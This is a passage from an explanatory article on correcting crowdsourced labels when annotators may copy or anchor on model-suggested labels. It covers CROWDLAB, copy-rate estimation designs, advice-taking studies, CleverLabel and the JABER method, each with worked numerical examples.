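- for the classifier: [1 − (disagreement with majority labels) / (the same error rate)] × √(average number of answers per item)

The researchers tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 images with labels from 511 people, chosen to include the least accurate annotators. One measure was the error rate among the 100 majority labels each method rated most doubtful, divided by the error rate among majority labels picked at random. With a standard image classifier, the ratio was 17.8 for CROWDLAB and 13.3 for Dawid and Skene's method. When the researchers added the classifier to Dawid and Skene's method as an extra annotator, the ratio fell to 8.6. One possible reason is that the classifier had learned from the majority labels and repeated some of their mistakes, which the method then counted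 as independent confirmation.

Software from the researchers' company makes the method easy to apply. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* demonstrates it on about 300 artificial items, where it raises accuracy from 86% to 98%. The guide recommends having another person check the least trustworthy labels. In the demonstration, the 15 lowest-scoring labels were 80% accurate, compared with 99% for the rest. However, the weak annotators in this demonstration made random mistakes and did not copy.

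If the organiser uses the model that suggested the labels as the classifier, the average counts its predictions twice, once directly and again through the annotators who copied them. Copying also inflates the model's weight, because the weight depends on agreement with the majority. With the three careful annotators in the running example, the model would weigh about as much as 1.5 annotators without copying and 2.2 if they copied half the time, although its accuracy would be the same.

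If two of the three annotators reject a suggestion to which the model gives a probability of 80%, CROWDLAB's average for the suggestion would rise from 51% without copying to 55% with it. The true probability would fall from 31% to 8%, because the one annotator who kept the suggestion may well have copied it.

A new classifier trained on the copied labels can learn the first model's consistent mistakes, as the email classifier did earlier. Testing it on items outside its training data will not expose such a mistake, because similar items in the training data have the same wrong label. Training it on labels that people gave without seeing suggestions is safer.

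An organiser who wants to use the original model's confidence can do so without counting it twice. Goh and colleagues describe a version of Dawid and Skene's method that replaces the overall frequency of each label with the classifier's probability for the item in question. Combining this with the correction for copying gives

posterior of *l* ∝ (model's probability of *l*) × (product, over annotators, of the copying-adjusted probability of each answer if *l* is true)

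The model's opinion then enters only through the first term, and must not be counted again as a separate source. If the copy rate is 50%, the model suggests A, and the annotators answer A, A and B, the posterior probability of A is 97% when the model gave A 99%, but only 33% when it gave A 60%. The organiser should first check the model's stated probabilities against known answers, because an overconfident model would make the labels overconfident too. Goh and colleagues found the version without the correction less accurate than CROWDLAB, but their tests did not cover copied suggestions.

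## When annotators neither simply copy nor judge independently

SURF and the fuller update both give each annotator one copy rate, which assumes that an annotator is equally likely to copy on every item. People are unlikely to work like that. They may copy mainly when an item is hard, or only when they have reason to think the model is right. They may read every item and still lean towards the suggested label, which would fit the New York experiment, where annotators took longer when they saw suggestions. Their trust in the model may grow during the job. Careful annotators may also make the same mistakes as the model without seeing its suggestions.

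### Hard items and shared mistakes

Suppose the annotator in the running example copies on 30% of the items the model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, because people are more likely to give up on items that are hard for the model. Careful labels are still 90% accurate. On known-answer items drawn from ordinary work, this annotator accepts 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93% of right suggestions and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73% of wrong ones. The known-answer estimator gives 0.93 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.66, but the true average copy rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

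If *c* is the accuracy of careful labels, the estimator works out as

estimate = (1 − *c*) × (copy rate on right suggestions) + *c* × (copy rate on wrong suggestions)

Here the wrong suggestions get nine tenths of the weight, although they make up only a fifth of the items.

Careful annotators look like copiers if they find the same items hard as the model does. If their labels are 95% accurate where the model is right and 70% accurate where it is wrong, the estimated copying rate is 0.95 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.25, even though nobody copies.

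| Behaviour | True copy rate | Known-answer estimate | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 38% of the time on every kind of item | 38% | 38% | 86% |
| Copies 30% where the model is right, 70% where it is wrong | 38% | 66% | 80% |
| Copies 70% where the model is right, 30% where it is wrong | 62% | 34% | 90% |
| Never copies, but shares some of the model's mistakes | 0% | 25% | 90% |

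The third annotator trusts the model selectively, perhaps having learned which kinds of item it handles well. They copy most of the time, yet their labels are slightly more accurate than if they had judged every item themselves (90.2% against 90%). An organiser who only wants good labels has no reason to discourage this selective copying. The second annotator's labels are slightly worse than the model's own, which could not happen in this example if they copied at a constant rate.

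The estimated copy rate of 66% is wrong, but it predicts how many of the model's errors survive better than the true average of 38% does. The second annotator leaves 73% of the model's wrong suggestions unchanged. We would expect 69% from a constant copy rate of 66%, and only 44% from a constant rate of 38%.

To find out how often people copy, the organiser has to break the link between hard items and wrong suggestions. Assigning suggestions at random does this, because hard and easy items then receive right and wrong suggestions equally often. These are the estimates from the three designs described earlier:

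| Design | Copying mainly on hard items (true rate 38%) | Shared mistakes, no copying (true rate 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, with the model's own suggestions | 66% | 25% |
| Withheld suggestions | 58% | 0% |
| Varied suggestions on randomly chosen items | 38% | 0% |

Withholding suggestions reveals mistakes that annotators share with the model, because people who never copy agree with the model just as often when they can't see its label. This method still overestimates copying on hard items, because it counts only the disagreements that disappear when the suggestion is shown, and most of those are on hard items. Varying the suggestions handles both shared mistakes and hard items, provided that people copy because of the item. If they copy because the displayed confidence is high, the organiser has to vary that too.

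### When a wrong copy rate still gives the right labels

Correcting labels requires knowing less about an annotator's behavior than measuring copying does. Acceptance rates of 93% for correct suggestions and 73% for wrong ones also fit an annotator who copies 66% of the time regardless of the item and is otherwise 79% accurate. Rates of 95% and 30% fit one who copies 25% of the time and is otherwise 93% accurate. With two possible labels, the corrected posteriors depend only on the acceptance rates, so they are the same whichever explanation is true.

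An organiser can leave out the copy rate and estimate a separate confusion matrix for each annotator and suggested label. This allows for copying, anchoring and shared mistakes without having to tell them apart. But it needs more data, because with ten labels there are 900 probabilities to estimate per annotator, compared with 91 in the mixture model.

Neither approach works if annotators give up on the same items. Suppose three people have acceptance rates of 93% and 73%, as above. In one case, each copies independently of the others. In the other, all three copy on exactly the same hard items and judge the rest independently. Out of 1,000 items:

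| Annotators who keep the suggestion | Copying independently: items | Suggestion right | Copying on the same items: items | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 721 | 89% | 788 | 82% |
| Two | 232 | 63% | 138 | 99% |
| One | 43 | 26% | 30 | 51% |
| None | 4 | 7% | 44 | 1% |

In the second case, a split vote proves that people were judging the item, so when two of the three annotators keep the suggestion, they are nearly always right. The errors are hidden among the unanimous acceptances. Relabelling the items that split two to one would therefore waste money here, although it was good advice for independent copiers. The problem shows up in the number of unanimous rejections, which is 44 instead of 4. A random sample of the unanimous acceptances is also worth relabelling, whatever their posteriors.

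### How people take advice

Experiments on advice give some idea of how annotators might respond to suggested labels. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers before chatbots were in wide use. In the main experiments, people dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm or guessed whether somebody earned at least $50,000. They answered on a slider from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other, saw advice, and could then move the slider. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with random adjustments, but half of the people believed it came from an AI.

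The researchers describe the response in two stages. In the first, which they call activation, a person decides whether to use the advice at all. In the second, integration, the person decides how far to move. The usual measure of the second stage is

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

so 0 means that the person ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it fully.

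People moved the slider noticeably in 34 to 55% of cases, depending on the task and the supposed source of the advice. They used the AI's advice more often on paintings, cities and incomes, and other people's advice more often on sarcasm, which matched their beliefs about who would do better. When they used the advice, its source made no detectable difference to how far they moved the slider.

Activation resembles the coin toss in the mixture model, except that its probability varies by item. When a person's confidence in their first answer was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they would move from it fell by about 44%. When the confidence expressed in the advice was one standard deviation higher, the odds rose by about 24%. The first result suggests that people rely on suggestions most for items they find hard, and the second is a form of selective trust.

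The mixture model fits worst when annotators integrate the suggestion with their own judgment, though this isn't visible in the stored labels. Consider a slider that runs from 0 ("definitely spam") to 100 ("definitely legitimate"), with advice of 80. Someone who starts at 40 and moves halfway to the advice ends at 60, so their label changes to the suggested one. Someone who starts at 10 and moves halfway ends at 45 and keeps their own label. Both gave the advice the same weight, but in a dataset the first looks like a copier and the second like someone who rejected the suggestion. Anchoring can therefore look just like copying on hard items.

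In a smaller test, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from a real image classifier. They changed their answers about 30% of the time, whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a person, and more experienced dermatologists did so less often. Like the pathology study, this work doesn't show how often people skip judging an item, because Vodrahalli and colleagues always asked for an answer before showing the advice.

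### Does trust grow during the job?

If an annotator copies 20% of the time in the first half of a job and 80% in the second, a qualifying test at the start will give a copy rate of 20%. Known-answer items spread evenly through the job will give the correct average of 50%, and comparing the halves will show the rise. With 25 right and 25 wrong suggestions in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points, so detecting a smaller change would require pooling results from several annotators.

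In an earlier study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021; a different team from the one behind the emissions experiment) looked for such a rise. They asked 21 students to label German tweets about pandemic measures as unrelated, neutral, supportive or opposed. Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The last seven saw the same model's suggestions in the first round, but in the second round the model was retrained on each student's own labels after every ten tweets. Each round had 100 tweets.

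Acceptance hardly changed between rounds, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. The researchers concluded that students who received good suggestions remained critical. The students corrected many errors, including 99 cases in which the fixed model had labelled an unrelated tweet as a neutral comment.

A steady acceptance rate shows that trust did not grow much over 200 tweets, but copying may still have been common, because a student who copies half the time throughout also has a steady rate. Most of the tweets had no expert label, so the wrong suggestions that students accepted can't be counted.

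Each student's set included 60 tweets with expert labels, but these came from the 200 tweets that the researchers had used to build the model. The fixed model's suggestions matched the expert label on 97% of them, so a student who copied every suggestion would have scored 97%, even though the model's accuracy on held-out tweets was 68%. The group with the fixed model scored 91%, and the group without suggestions scored 71%. Copying raises scores on quality checks of this kind, so an organiser should keep known-answer items out of the model's training data.

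The average also hid large differences between people. One student in the retrained group spent less than a second per label on average and accepted almost every suggestion, while everyone else took at least seven seconds. The researchers removed that student's labels. The other students' acceptance rates in that group diverged in the second round. Students who made more corrections got a model that differed more from the original, but this did not always make them accept more suggestions, and one student accepted fewer as the model adapted.

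### CleverLabel

Some corrections require only an estimate of how much suggesting a label raises the share of annotators who choose it. They suit ambiguous items, for which an organiser may want to keep the whole spread of opinion, such as 70% "car" and 30% "van", instead of a single answer. This spread is called a soft label in machine learning.

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, compared labels for images collected with and without a proposed class. On four datasets, showing the proposal raised the share of people choosing it by 5 to 12 percentage points. The more people would have chosen the class unaided, the more accepted it, and the relationship was close to a straight line:

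*A* = δ + (*u* − δ)*P*

*A* is the share of annotators who accept the proposal, *P* is the share who would choose the same class without seeing the proposal, and *u* is an upper limit close to 1. With *u* = 1, this is the mixture model's formula for acceptance, with δ in place of the copy rate. But δ describes the group's answers, so it can be the same whether a few people copy everything or many lean slightly toward the proposal.

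The researchers checked the formula by simulating annotators and comparing the simulated answers with the real ones. The simulation misplaced 2 to 5% of answers, while a simulation that ignored the proposals misplaced 5 to 11%. A version in which annotators were also drawn to the most popular label did slightly better on two of the four datasets.

CleverLabel, the correction method, turns the formula round:

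*P* = (*A* − δ) / (*u* − δ)

If 80% accept a proposal, δ is 10% and *u* is 99%, the corrected share is 0.70 / 0.89 = 79%. The method divides the other 21% among the remaining classes in proportion to the answers of annotators who rejected the proposal. Because only one or two annotators may have rejected it, the method then blends the result with the typical pattern of confusion for the most likely class, giving that pattern a weight of a quarter.

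The correction depends heavily on δ. The researchers used 10% for most tests because organisers seldom know the true value. The values they measured ranged from 10% for everyday objects to 58% for plankton. At 58%, the corrected share in the example would be 54% instead of 79%. On the four datasets, CleverLabel with blending removed between 20% and 65% of the increase that the proposals had caused.

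The paper's main result, labels up to 29.8% closer to the true spread of opinion at 30% lower cost, depends on simulated annotators and on proposals making labelling ten times faster. The cost figure also excludes the ten unaided answers on each of 100 images that were used to learn the confusion patterns. The researchers recommend labelling without proposals if bias is unacceptable and proposals make the work less than about three times as fast.

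### The object-detection audit

In September 2026, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, including Schmarje, used CleverLabel on a much larger job. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, they relabelled COCO, Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and KITTI, four well-known image collections used to test object detectors. They found many objects that the original annotators had missed, and their version of KITTI has 60% more objects than the original. At least 11 people then chose a class for each object. The question on the screen proposed the class chosen by the person who had first marked the object, so this was closer to the censuses' dependent verification than to model-assisted annotation.

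To measure the effect of the proposals, the team had 11 people label 1,000 objects from each collection without a proposed class. For COCO, they did this for 1,000 objects in each of 11 categories. They also shuffled the objects so that people could not get into the habit of giving the same answer. These are some of the average shares who chose the proposed class:

| Images | Without a proposal | With a proposal | After correction |
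|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |

The formula for withheld suggestions would give a copy rate of 63% for kitchen objects, 45% for Pascal VOC and less than zero for KITTI, so a copy rate measured on one kind of item can't be used for another. Some of the difference may come from the order of the objects, which the team shuffled when it removed the proposal.

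Answering without a proposal took about twice as long, which the team considered too expensive for the whole project. Checking a sample this way took much less work. The 14 sets of 1,000 objects needed 154,000 answers, which at roughly four seconds each is about 170 hours out of a total budget of 5,000 hours. Proposals made annotation only about twice as fast, which is below the threefold threshold in the 2023 advice, so a project that needed unbiased labels would have had good reason to avoid them altogether.

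For each set of images, the team used the unaided answers to choose one of 371 candidate corrections. They chose it using half of the objects and kept the other half for checking, though the figures in the table cover both halves. One candidate, CleverLabel Lite, multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescales the shares to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.5, a 90% share becomes 82% and a 60% share becomes 43%. Another option was to leave an object's shares unchanged if few people had accepted the proposed class, because annotators had evidently disagreed with it already.

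For Pascal VOC and kitchen objects, the correction removed more than half of the average bias but improved the labels of individual objects much less. Penquitt and colleagues measured the distance between each object's soft label and the unaided one, which fell by only 7% for Pascal VOC and 9% for kitchen objects. Some of the remaining distance is due to chance, since each soft label is based on a limited number of answers. But a correction that depends only on the vote shares also treats two objects with the same votes alike, even if people copied the suggestion for one and recognised the other.

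If every annotator accepted the proposed label, both versions leave that label's share at 100%, apart from any blending. CleverLabel is also designed to estimate what annotators would have answered unaided, which is not always correct. It will keep mistakes that annotators share with the source of the proposal, and it may undo some of the benefit of a good proposal.

### Deciding after each judgement

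Both versions of CleverLabel work on answers that somebody has already collected. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, published in November, deal with what to do next when an item has a label and the people or models who might check it could share a bias. After each judgement, their method chooses between five actions:

- accept the current label,
- ask another judge whether it is right,
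- get a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ,
- send the item to an arbitrator for a final decision,
- leave it unresolved.

JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two facts: whether the label is right, and whether a shared bias affects the item. It updates all of these probabilities after each judgement. Suppose that judges support a right label 73% of the time when there is no bias, and a wrong label equally often when a bias favours it. Suppose also that the label starts with a 60% chance of being right, that there is a 25% chance of a bias in its favour, and that seven of ten judges support it. A method that ignores bias would give the label a 99% chance of being right, while JABER would give it 81%. Yang and colleagues prove that in such a case repeated checks never change the odds between "right" and "wrong but favoured by the bias", so asking more judges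 of the same kind could not settle whether the label is right.

A different kind of judgement can help if the bias affects it less. To decide whether to pay for one, JABER works through the possible results of the next few actions and picks the action with the lowest expected total cost. This cost includes the price of each judgement and the penalties for a wrong final label and for leaving the item unresolved. For example, if a label is 81% likely to be correct and the penalty for a wrong label is 20, accepting the label has an expected cost of 3.8.

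In simulations with a high penalty for errors, JABER's expected cost was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately, and 10.05% lower than that of a version that looked only one step ahead. The simulated judges' behavior matched JABER's assumptions. When the researchers gave the judges somewhat different response patterns, JABER still beat the version with separate tracking by 2 to 6%.

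A test with real language models used 40 factual claims, eight of which started with the wrong label. The models that checked or replaced a label saw a background account that could be misleading, while the arbitrating model looked up evidence without seeing that account. JABER got all 40 labels right. So did four of the seven alternatives, including one that fixed the order of its checks in advance and took the same actions as JABER on every claim. The version that ignored bias got one claim wrong. With so few claims, the test shows that the method can work but gives little evidence that it works better than simpler ones.

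JABER's advantage also depended on the penalties. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, its total cost was 19% higher than the version that tracked correctness and bias separately. In a separate test on health questions, its calibration estimated that new labels were 73% accurate, but they were 80% accurate. It left every item unresolved, although replacing every label would have had a lower total cost as long as new labels were cheap.

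The method requires knowing in advance how reliable each kind of judgement is and how strongly each bias affects it. It handles only two labels, and it assumes that a bias stays the same throughout the checks on an item and that judgements are otherwise independent. The tests used language models as judges, so they don't show how well the method would work with human annotators.

An organiser can use one of its checks without the rest of the method: comparing how often later judgements support the initial choice when it is right and when it is wrong. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons between AI answers, the rates were 68.8% and 68.5%, so paying for more judgements was pointless. It is worth running this check on some items with known answers before adding reviewers to a project with suggested labels. If reviewers support right and wrong labels about equally often, the next reviewer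 should work without seeing the suggestion.
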